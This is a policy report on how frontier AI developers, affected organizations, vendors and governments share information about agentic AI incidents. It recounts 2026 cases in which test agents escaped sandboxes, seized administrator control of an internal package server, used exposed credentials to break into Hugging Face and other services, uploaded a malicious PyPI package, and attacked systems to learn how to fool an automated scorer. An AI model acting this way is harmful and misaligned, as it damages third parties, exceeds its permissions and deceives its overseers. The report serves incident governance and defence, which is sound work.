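# Sharing dangerous AI incidents between developers and the organizations they affect

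## What has to be shared, between whom, and why companies hold back

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable AI models, called frontier models. Their current models often work as agents, pursuing a goal set by a person or a test program over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agentic AI incident is an event in which such a system causes, or nearly causes, unauthorized access or other serious harm, whether or not a person directed it. For example, OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

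Nobody sees the whole of such an event. The developer has a record of the agent's instructions and actions, while the affected organization knows what happened on its own machines but may not know whose model was responsible. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI incidents in general. The signals are spread across partner companies, cloud providers and application makers, none of which has a full view. Automated monitoring also leaves gaps. The paper cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

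An incident can involve four kinds of party besides the developer. An outside evaluation vendor builds or runs tests for the developer, and may hold logs that the developer lacks. An affected organization, or victim, is any body outside the developer whose systems, data or accounts the incident touched. A software supplier makes a product with a flaw that the agent used, and needs to hear about it early because its other customers run the same product. A government body may be a regulator or a cybersecurity agency, and is sometimes the victim. OpenAI had to deal with most of these at once in July. It worked with Hugging Face, told the supplier of the flawed software, began notifying the owners of other services where its models had used accounts, and brought in outside assessors. Someone who had no part in the incident may also report it. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments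 in AI safety* (2026), the research lab Transluce told the Canadian government in late September about apparent hacking attempts by AI agents in May and June.

### Four acts of disclosure

People use "disclosure" for at least four different acts. The most careful attempt to separate them is *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body of frontier developers. It defines three of them. Information sharing goes on all the time and in several directions, so that everyone learns. Incident reporting is formal notice to a government authority after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response is containing an incident and recovering from it while it is still unfolding.

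| Act | Who speaks | Who listens | What it is for | FMF term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange among developers | Any developer with a finding | Other developers | Fixing a weakness before it causes a second incident | Information sharing |
| Notice to affected organizations | Usually the developer; sometimes the victim speaks first | The body whose systems the agent touched | Containment, checking for damage, repair | Part of incident response |
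| Report to government | The developer, usually under a legal duty | A designated authority | Oversight | Incident reporting |
| Public disclosure | Anyone who knows | Everyone | Accountability, and warning victims whom nobody has identified | None |

Notice to victims fits the FMF's scheme only loosely. Its comparison table names "affected parties" among the actors in incident response, but in its text the developer's own technical, legal and security teams lead the process. The outsiders it mentions are lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and government agencies, not a company that has just discovered an intruder and wants to know what the intruder took. Public disclosure has no place in the scheme, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent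 research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws at the time.

Whether a developer is sharing or reporting does not depend only on who receives the information. A developer that informally briefs a regulator on early test results is sharing, but it is reporting when it files a notice because a law requires it. The FMF warns against letting sharing trigger a reporting duty, because companies would then limit what they say in the sharing forum. FMF members have an interest in this warning, since they would bear the duty. The argument is still plausible, because companies have more reason to be guarded when a candid remark also starts a legal deadline.

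### Indicators, near misses and ISACs

An indicator is a technical trace of an intrusion that others can look for in their own logs. Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016), in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, published by the US standards institute NIST, give examples such as a suspicious domain name, the network address of a server that an attacker controls, or the hash of a malicious file (a short string computed from the file that identifies it). Indicators are the easiest thing to share because a company can pass on a file hash without describing the incident, and the receiver can search for it automatically. A victim can also send an indicator to every developer and ask whether it appears in their logs (a matching request). But an indicator doesn't explain why another developer's agents might behave the same way. To understand that, investigators need the context that Sidhu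 and colleagues want companies to preserve: the agent's actions, changes to its task or permissions, the documented safeguards, and who approved what. This context is more useful for preventing a repeat, but it is also what a company would least like to see used in court.

A near miss is an event that breached a safety boundary but caused no known outside harm, such as an agent leaving its test environment but not accessing anyone else's systems. Sources disagree on whether near misses count as incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition that includes events that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes them. Sidhu and colleagues compare these definitions with those of the OECD and the EU's AI Act, which require actual harm. They also find that AI has no widely adopted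 system for collecting near misses, though mature high-risk industries collect them routinely. The FMF would leave near misses to voluntary channels, while GovAI would make reporting them mandatory.

The word "known" in the definition matters because what looks like a near miss in the developer's logs may be an intrusion in another organization's. The developer cannot always find out without asking that organization.

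An Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, is a membership body for companies in one sector to exchange information about cyber threats. The idea goes back to a US presidential directive of May 1998. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) describes the plan, in which members would tell each other about breaches and how to prevent them, and the government would share its own threat information through the same channel. Banks, telecommunications firms and energy companies formed ISACs, and in January 2001 nineteen technology companies announced one for their industry (Gal-Or and Ghose, *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, 2005). The White House ordered an AI-ISAC in 2025, but in February 2026 an official of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported only an "ongoing policy dialogue" (Nextgov,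 *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). That July, the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still proposed creating an AI-focused ISAC or an equivalent body.

### Why voluntary sharing falls short

Some obstacles face only the company that provides information. Johnson and colleagues note that its lawyers may restrict what it says, and that it may insist on anonymity, which protects its reputation but leaves receivers less sure what to believe. McGregor (2026) describes the problem in AI more bluntly in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and had hoped that companies would contribute to a shared pool of incident data, but eight years later they mostly have not. A plaintiff's lawyer could use an honest account of how a product caused harm against the company that wrote it, so the companies that best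 understand a failure have the most reason not to write it down.

The economic work on the early ISACs suggests that companies hold back reports for reasons besides fear of lawsuits, and that removing this fear would not be enough to bring the reports in.

Gordon and colleagues model two firms. Firm *i* spends an amount *x*ᵢ on security and passes on a portion θᵢ of what it learns, where 0 means nothing and 1 means everything. Its probability of suffering a breach, *P*ᵢ, falls with its own spending and with what the other firm passes on, θⱼ*x*ⱼ. A breach costs it *L*ᵢ. The firm chooses its spending to minimize

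*P*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, θⱼ*x*ⱼ) · *L*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ

that is, its expected loss plus its security budget. If some authority can enforce sharing at no cost, both firms gain. One of the paper's own breach functions, *P*ᵢ = 1/[(*x*ᵢ + 1)(θⱼ*x*ⱼ + 1)], shows how much. Take a loss of 100 for each firm, a figure picked for easy arithmetic. A firm on its own does best to spend 9; it then faces a 10% chance of a breach and an expected total cost of 19. If both firms must pass on three quarters of what they know, each spends 4, the chance of a breach drops to 5%, and the total cost drops to 9. (With other breach functions security can get slightly worse, because firms cut their budgets too far for that, but total costs still fall.)

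When each firm chooses its own θ, sharing more raises a firm's own costs. If firm 1 passes on more, firm 2 can spend less on its own security and so has less to pass back. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the only equilibrium is no sharing at all. Strictly, their proof rules out only equilibria in which both firms share, because a firm that receives nothing also loses nothing by giving. They reach this result without counting lawsuits or bad publicity, and they deliberately leave out any gain a firm might make from a rival's breach.

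They propose a system of charges. The sharing group bills each member for the losses that the other members suffer, and pays it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those members would expect if everyone behaved optimally. Each firm's bill then rises and falls with the whole group's costs. The group would have to verify every loss and know how each member's spending affects its risk, which the authors acknowledge is an extreme case. They had little data on actual behavior. In a 2002 survey they cite, about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% notified an ISAC.

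Gal-Or and Ghose include customers in their model, and the result is less bleak. Two rivals choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Sharing has what they call leakage costs, because word of a breach may get out and drive customers away, some of them to the rival. Each further disclosure hurts more than the last. But customers may also trust a firm more when they know that its competitor is sharing with it. The firms share some information, though never all of it, if this effect on trust is positive and large enough, and they share nothing if it is negative. Even when they do share, they share less than would maximize their joint profits, and that amount is itself less than would be best for society. Sharing is profitable in this model partly because it softens price competition, so Gal-Or and Ghose want the law to keep firms that share from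 colluding on prices.

Which model fits AI developers better depends largely on whether customers reward candor. Customers might reward a security vendor for pooling its findings with competitors, but it is less clear that they would reward a developer for announcing that its agent broke into another company. Both models also leave out the victim. In them, firms warn each other about outside attackers, whereas in many agentic incidents the developer's own system did the damage, and the victim it warns may sue. A hospital or small software firm that an agent happened to hit also has nothing to offer in return. Developers are therefore probably more reluctant to notify victims than either model implies.

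### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers each have one incident a year that the other four could learn from. A developer that shares its incident loses 6 units, 4 from legal risk and 2 from staff time and embarrassment. Each of the other four gains 3 units, for a total of 12.

If all five firms share their incidents, each pays 6, receives 12 and ends the year 6 ahead. A firm that withholds its incidents while the others share ends the year 12 ahead. If no other firm shares, a firm ends at 0 by withholding and at −6 by sharing. Withholding leaves a firm 6 better off whatever the others do, so no firm shares and the group forgoes a total gain of 30.

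A new law could remove the legal risk entirely, give firms that stay silent a 30% chance of a fine of 10, or do both.

| Rule | Cost of speaking | Expected cost of silence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | Silence |
| Legal protection only | 2 | 0 | Silence |
| Penalty only | 6 | 3 | Silence |
| Protection and penalty | 2 | 3 | The firm speaks |

Complete legal protection is not enough by itself here, because sharing still costs the firm 2 and the benefit still goes to others. The penalty is not enough by itself either, because the firm would rather risk the fine. At the same odds of discovery, the fine would have to exceed 20 to work without legal protection, but only 6.67 with it. Raising the odds of discovery has the same effect as raising the fine, which is one reason matching requests matter.

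A group could impose the penalty without a government by cutting a silent member off from everyone else's reports, which in this example would leave the member 12 a year worse off. But silence is hard to detect, since a developer that hides an incident looks just like one that had none.

Real firms would also benefit from sharing, for example by getting help with the investigation or some credit with customers. If that benefit were worth 3, legal protection alone would be enough, which is roughly the situation Gal-Or and Ghose describe. But in another respect, the example makes legal protection look better than it is. Some of the 4 in legal risk is money that a victim would have won in court, and a law that spares the developer this cost shifts it to the victim.

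## Who told whom in the incidents of 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence on who knew what, and when, comes from the developers. The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is the best documented, because Hugging Face, the victim, also published an account. The main source on Anthropic is one long post by the company. The evidence on Meta and on Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, consists of press reports and a few official statements.

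### Warnings inside OpenAI, May to July

In May and June OpenAI was training and testing experimental models in an environment that was supposed to keep many of them off the internet. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, agents had found a way around this restriction by May 26. Around then, an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board. The agents had set up the board inside Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran internally to supply software packages. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom the team told.

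The next warning came on June 27, when a security monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit software flaws, and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The activity continued for another week, until it caused an Artifactory outage late on July 4. After another alert on July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the system. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had internet access again.

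According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board. Yet responders to the June 27 alert had come across it eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen it in May. So the first failure was in sharing information within a single company. A channel between companies would not have helped at this stage, because the people who would have used it lacked the relevant facts.

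OpenAI did tell one outside company promptly. On July 6, a day after finding the damage, it reported the flaw in Artifactory to JFrog, which makes the software. The software industry has an established routine in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker, and the maker fixes it. There was no similar routine for telling other companies that agents had been escaping from their test environments.

OpenAI may already have had an affected organization to notify. On May 26, its agents had used Hugging Face users' access tokens, which were exposed on the public internet, to write files and create a repository on Hugging Face. This was nearly eight weeks before OpenAI told Hugging Face about any such activity. OpenAI has no evidence that it was connected to the July break-in. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew about the May activity at the time, since investigators may have reconstructed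 it only in July or August. The team that saw the unauthorized internet access could have found out only by checking which sites the agents had accessed.

### Two investigations of the same break-in

Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, July 11, and Hugging Face cut them off on Monday, July 13. Its monitoring, which used language models to sort security signals, had flagged the intrusion. The company disclosed the intrusion publicly on July 16. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed it to an autonomous agent system and said that the company had reviewed more than 17,000 recorded events, had informed law enforcement, and was working with outside forensic specialists.

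Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. It mentioned two possibilities, a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its restrictions and a freely downloadable model without restrictions. The real source was a developer's own test, which Hugging Face had not mentioned. It had no channel for asking every developer at once. Meanwhile, it publicly described the intruder as an attacker, which was a reasonable reading of its logs.

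OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, July 17, but as a customer, to ask whether the breach had exposed its data. Each company had part of the evidence. OpenAI's part was in its own research environment, where the agents had posted stolen Hugging Face credentials on their message board. But nobody yet had a reason to ask whether OpenAI's models had been involved.

The link came from a different alert, which a monitoring tool raised at 12:03 UTC on July 19 for odd activity by internal accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders tied the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37, but they did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of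 them in its own response to the break-in. It had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same sequence, based on a talk OpenAI gave on August 5 at the security conference Black Hat. OpenAI had sent Hugging Face a routine request that happened to work as a matching request. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that its models were probably involved, and told the public on July 21.

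| Event | Days before the break-in began (July 11) | Days before OpenAI told Hugging Face (July 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team sees unauthorized internet access (taken as May 26) | 46 | 55 |
| First security alert, June 27 | 14 | 23 |
| Second alert, July 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Break-in begins, July 11 | 0 | 9 |
| Hugging Face cuts the agents off, July 13 | – | 7 |
| Hugging Face goes public, July 16 | – | 4 |
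| OpenAI makes contact as a customer, July 17 | – | 3 |
| Third alert, July 19 | – | 1 |

OpenAI and Hugging Face took less than a day to compare notes. Nearly all the delay came earlier, while OpenAI did not know it had anything to compare. It might have found out sooner if Hugging Face had been able to circulate the hostname. That depends on when Hugging Face noticed the hostname, for which neither company has given a date, and on whether anyone recognized it as OpenAI's. OpenAI also believes that better monitoring alone would have been enough. It had tools that scan the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these tools would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

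Hugging Face had already ended the break-in before the last week of delay, but it was still investigating an unknown attacker that week when the developer could have supplied the agents' own records. Other affected services also had to wait.

### What OpenAI added later

The July 21 post was early, and OpenAI said at the time that it was preliminary. In it, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally, which was true of the July 19 alert. OpenAI did not mention that the team had connected this activity to Hugging Face only through an exchange with the victim, or that there had been warnings in May, June and early July.

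On July 28 OpenAI added that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident. They had used one account as a relay and another to store data, and had only read from the remaining two. The models had gotten into "a few" more accounts this way in other evaluations. OpenAI said it would keep notifying the owners of the services directly, but it did not name them.

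Reuters nevertheless learned from a person familiar with the matter that one of the services was Modal, a cloud platform, according to Quartz (2026). Modal said that the agents had exploited a flaw in a customer's code and that its own infrastructure was sound, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI's August report agrees with this. It names Modal but calls the owner of the storage account's platform only "Organization 1". Leaving a victim unnamed can be a courtesy, but it also means that the service's other customers cannot tell from public reports whether they should check their own systems. When agents enter a customer's account on another company's platform, both the customer and the platform's owner need to be notified, but OpenAI's July update promised notice only to the owners of the services.

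Hugging Face published technical details sooner than OpenAI did. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) appeared on July 27, two weeks after the break-in ended. The company's chief executive also wanted OpenAI to release the details of the hack for the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). OpenAI published its 37-page report on August 26, 44 days after the break-in ended and 36 days after it first acknowledged its role. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) found OpenAI's report notably less technical than Hugging Face's and pointed out that it omitted the prompt the researchers had given the agents.

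The August documents contained the most uncomfortable facts, including the late-May sighting and the decision on June 27 not to stop the run. Neither is in Willison's timeline of the Black Hat talk three weeks earlier. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In its blog post the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault.

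This sequence suggests that a deadline for the first notice is not enough. OpenAI gave its first notice about a day after it understood what had happened, which is quick by most standards. But other developers would probably have learned most from the account of the missed warnings, which came five weeks later.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI also let in outside researchers. On July 29 it agreed on terms with METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety group. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR then worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 records of agent runs and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000.

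The outside reviewers corrected OpenAI's explanation of the attack. OpenAI wrote in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents could already produce the solutions. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Outside reviewers with access can therefore correct a developer's first account even when the developer is cooperating in good faith. On their first visit, the reviewers had only about 285 run records, chosen by OpenAI, and they revised their report significantly as they received more.

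But the review does not establish who at OpenAI knew what. OpenAI limited the review to the period from June 26 to July 13, which leaves out the sighting in late May and the week when the companies discovered they were investigating the same event. The alerts of June 27 and July 5 fall within that period, but almost all the records were from July 7 or later. The review also excluded OpenAI's own investigation process, the extent of the security compromise, and the planned fixes. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

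OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the reviewers' text. The reviewers say that, apart from the removals they note, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. They also say they knew their report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting and editing. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". They are right that no outsider tested the part of the story in which OpenAI looks worst, though the word is strong for a review that got more access than usual. The security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's outside lawyers, and OpenAI has described its role without publishing a separate CrowdStrike report.

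### Anthropic searches its own records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began looking for similar cases among its own tests on Thursday, July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By Friday, Anthropic had identified three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organization. On Monday, July 27, it notified the three organizations and Irregular, the evaluation vendor whose test environment the models had been using. It published the report on July 30.

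The search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them led to break-ins, four of which were at the same organization. The break-ins happened because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left internet access open when the models had been told there was none. In the most serious case, the model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

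The earliest incidents dated from April, so at least one organization went between 88 and 117 days without being told, depending on the day in April. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Without the review they might never have known. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published, so this organization could have read about its own break-in without recognizing itself. (Anthropic did not name any of the three.)

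There may have been other victims. In one incident the model put a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a scanner belonging to a security company, and Anthropic counts that company among the three affected organizations. Anthropic informed PyPI and gave it indicators, but does not say who owned the other 14 systems or whether it tried to contact them.

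Anthropic calls the review proactive and contrasts its own discovery of the incidents with OpenAI's case. This is partly fair, because no victim had complained. But Anthropic also says that it began the review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and the evidence had been in Anthropic's records since April. In one run, the model stopped after concluding on its own that its target was real, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular learned about the open connection until the July review. It is better for a model to stop when it recognizes a mistake than to carry on, but stopping does not alert anyone that there is a victim to notify.

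Anthropic's review was also limited to cybersecurity evaluations, despite the number of runs it covered. The earliest trouble at OpenAI came from ordinary training tasks, one of which involved filling in a spreadsheet, so a search like Anthropic's would have missed it.

The three days between identifying the incidents and notifying the organizations fell over a weekend. Anthropic does not explain the gap, but may have spent some of it finding the right people to contact. The Hugging Face break-in also ran over a weekend, so a weekend delay matters when a victim's stolen credentials may still work.

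Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, which would have access to all the transcripts and be able to run the relevant models. This would be broader access than reviewers had at OpenAI, where they could not query the main model involved. In a later post about changes made over the previous month, Anthropic still described the review as planned.

### Meta and Moonshot

The problem at Irregular affected a second developer. On August 5 Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, after an error by its testing partner gave the model internet access (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). The Information reported the incident first, and Meta confirmed it to Fortune (2026). According to a Reuters report in Shepparton News, The Information said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had altered the victim's internal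 systems. The same report quotes a spokesperson for Irregular calling it the "exact same" issue that Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

Irregular had known about the issue since July 27 at the latest, nine days before Meta's statement. There is no public date for when it told Meta, when Meta identified the break-in, or when either of them told the victim. Irregular was well placed to pass a warning along because it could check which of its clients had used the same setup, but an arrangement among developers alone would not include it. Two days after Meta's disclosure, a US senator, Blunt Rochester (2026), wrote to the company's chief executive to express serious concern about its safeguards, monitoring and governance. The letter still referred to an undisclosed third party. Meta had told the BBC that it would publish more once it had established the facts, according to *Meta AI Agent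 Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026).

Moonshot's case became public through Frontier Security, an American startup that was testing Moonshot's Kimi K3 when the model got out onto the public internet. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026) attributes the test environment to the UK's AI safety institute. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports a dispute over whether the model's behavior or the test's configuration was to blame. Frontier Security described access to the internet, including the code-hosting site GitHub, which is closer to a near miss than to the break-ins at the other developers.

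Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Moonshot has no record of what the model does there. For such models, the organization running the agent holds the logs, and a duty that falls only on developers would not cover that organization.

### A campaign with an attacker behind it

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations and had succeeded in a few. Anthropic had noticed the activity about two months earlier, in mid-September. Over about ten days, it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts, notified affected organizations and contacted the authorities.

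In this case the developer found the misuse itself and had started telling victims within days, whereas the incidents in Anthropic's own tests went unnoticed, the longest for at least three months. Monitoring probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic watches its public products for misuse, but the 2026 tests ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring because they were meant to measure what the models could do. Blame may also matter, since in 2026 Anthropic had to tell organizations that its own test had broken into their systems.

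### How the cases came to light

Hugging Face discovered the break-in because it had good detection and people to respond over a weekend. Most victims can't be expected to have both, and the two organizations that Anthropic reached had seen nothing. OpenAI discovered its role by chance, when it asked for credentials to be replaced that Hugging Face had already replaced. Anthropic searched because a rival had just disclosed an incident. The public first heard about Meta's incident from a news site and about Moonshot's from an outside tester. Transluce told the Canadian government about the hacking attempts about three months or more after they happened.

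A victim could not rely on any of these routes, and they also make the number of known incidents a poor guide to the real number. METR had already collected 44 cases of misbehavior by the big developers' agents, including escapes from test environments, fabricated results and actions that users had not wanted, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Most of these may not have involved an outside victim. METR wants companies to track such events systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones.

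Disclosure seems to prompt more disclosure. OpenAI's openness led Anthropic, a competitor, to check its own records, and within two days it found three break-ins, the earliest of which had been in the records for about three months. As a result, two organizations learned that an AI model had broken into their systems. The economic models of sharing leave out this benefit, which came in addition to the lesson OpenAI passed on.

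## What cybersecurity sharing groups have and have not achieved

Banks, hospitals and power companies faced a simpler version of this problem long before AI developers did. Each organization saw the attacks on its own systems but little of what was happening to others. To share that information, they formed Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), a model in use for more than 25 years.

### How an ISAC works

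Suppose a bank finds a website that imitates its login page. An employee submits the address to the ISAC, with or without the bank's name. The ISAC's analysts check the submission, remove identifying details if the bank wants to stay anonymous, add what they know from other reports, and send the result to members. Other banks' security software can load the address and block it, often without anyone reading the report. For urgent threats, the ISAC may also hold a conference call.

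The sender can limit how far recipients pass the information on, usually with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol.

| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it directly, such as those in a meeting |
| Amber | People who need it in the recipient's organization and among its clients (a stricter version leaves out the clients) |
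| Green | The wider community, but not through public channels |
| Clear | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share a report more widely than its label allows has to ask the source. The labels are a convention rather than a law, so the main deterrent to carelessness is that other members may stop sharing information with the careless member. The labels can also make it harder to warn a victim outside the group. If a developer noticed in another developer's red report that an agent had probably been inside a hospital's network, it could not warn the hospital without the other developer's permission.

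Large groups often share their most sensitive material only with a smaller circle of members. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked in the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group that anyone could join. The coalition had private channels for just over 100 volunteers whose identities the organizers had checked through their social media profiles.

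Most ISACs charge by tier. In the mid-2010s, the financial sector's FS-ISAC charged from $250 to $49,940 a year. Members in the higher tiers received services such as machine-readable data feeds and a member directory, while firms that paid nothing received only limited notices of critical threats. Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, from the same period, estimated that sharing, including joining a group, probably cost less than $100,000. A small clinic would find that much harder to afford than a large bank would.

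### From the 1998 directive to looser groups

The 1998 presidential directive left most of the design of ISACs to industry, and financial firms launched FS-ISAC the following year. When the ILOVEYOU virus spread in May 2000, a financial-sector sharing group knew about it hours before the government did but did not alert the relevant agencies directly, according to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an article from the think tank CNAS. The group may still have served its own members well. An AI arrangement that included only developers could fail in the same way, because the organizations that most need the warning would be outside it.

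In 2015 a presidential order encouraged a looser kind of group, the Information Sharing and Analysis Organization, which can form around a region or any other common interest. The Department of Homeland Security's *Information Sharing and Awareness* presents this as a way to reach companies that previously had no chance to take part. A CNAS article credits CISA 2015, passed the same year, with fueling the growth of both kinds of group. The article gives no membership figures, and one of its three authors runs a sharing organization.

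### Who contributes and who only reads

A sharing group can have many members but little sharing. More than 4,000 people and organizations joined the COVID coalition in its first three months. The organizers admitted 738 users to a closed group for submitting indicators in machine-readable form. Bouwman and colleagues, who had joined openly as researchers, found that only 47 of those users submitted any, and that ten users made 90% of the contributions. Activity peaked about a week and a half after the founding and had nearly stopped by July. The researchers note a similar pattern at PhishTank, a public project that collects fraudulent websites, where the ten most active members made about 70% of submissions.

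The coalition was an extreme case because it charged no fee and asked nothing else of its members. But paying members also free-ride. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, acknowledges in a practitioner's guide that some ISAC members consume more than they contribute and still keep all the benefits.

Free-riding does limited harm when there are enough active contributors. By May 2020, more than 60,000 internet addresses had downloaded the coalition's list of malicious sites, and many of the organizations behind them probably had nothing to contribute. The list was meant to help free-riders of this kind, such as small hospitals without a security team.

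For *To share or not to share*, Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019) surveyed 262 members of one ISAC. They tested whether members shared more if they thought sharing was worthwhile, expected something in return, hoped to build a reputation, or trusted others to send useful information, and less if sharing took too much effort. They found significant associations between such motives and sharing. The survey can't show whether the motives came before the sharing, since people may come to trust a group because they have been active in it. It also leaves out everyone who never joined. The point about effort is still useful to someone designing a sharing group, because every extra rule for labeling and storing information takes up the time of the few people who contribute.

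### What government auditors heard

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed officials from 14 federal agencies and representatives of seven outside bodies for *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023). The outside bodies included the ISACs for electricity and for state and local governments. The agencies used 11 methods to exchange threat information with companies. All 14 gave briefings and issued written products, and nine worked with ISACs. Twenty of the 21 agencies and outside bodies said strong relationships helped. The interviewees also named six common barriers.

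| Barrier | Federal agencies naming it (of 14) | Outside bodies naming it (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Classified or sensitive information held back | 9 | 4 |
| Too little money and other resources | 8 | 5 |
| Information that arrives late | 7 | 3 |
| Too little sharing by choice | 9 | 0 |
| Information that recipients cannot act on | 5 | 4 |
| Weak or missing relationships | 6 | 2 |

Nine agencies complained that companies shared too little voluntarily, but none of the outside bodies did. The questions were open-ended, so the outside bodies may not have thought to mention it, but most of them represent the companies that would be withholding information. They had their own complaints about what they received from the government. One said the FBI briefed it on a threat about five months after the threat was identified. Developers and affected organizations will probably disagree similarly about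 who is withholding information.

GAO did not test whether any of the 11 methods prevented attacks, and the agencies could not have told GAO whether the methods worked. GAO recommended that the White House's cyber director set measures of results and that the cybersecurity agency CISA assess whether the mix of methods was right. According to GAO's follow-up, both recommendations were still open after its latest exchange with CISA in September 2025. CISA had supplied agendas and notes from new monthly briefings, but no assessment of how the briefings compared with its other activities.

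### How good the shared indicators are

Indicators are easier to study than candor because researchers can collect and count them. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and eight feeds of file hashes, using data from December 2017 to July 2018. The sources included public lists, paid services and Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed platform on which hundreds of companies shared data.

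The feeds overlapped far less than they would have if each had caught most of the threats it was looking for. For malware, botnets, exploits and spam, more than 97% of addresses appeared in only one feed. Some feeds list machines that scan the internet for weaknesses. Li and colleagues checked these feeds against a "telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses that records whatever contacts it. Over three months the telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanning machines, and all the scanning feeds together listed less than 2% of them. Even among the more active scanners, the feeds listed only about a tenth. Most feeds listed a typical scanner one to three days after the telescope first recorded it.

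Some feeds also listed addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and other ordinary services, so a company that blocked every listed address would have lost access to sites it used. This would be a bigger problem with AI agents. In July OpenAI's agents used accounts on legitimate services to relay traffic and store data, and the address of such a service is weak evidence by itself. The traces that linked OpenAI to the Hugging Face break-in, such as one server's hostname, were more specific.

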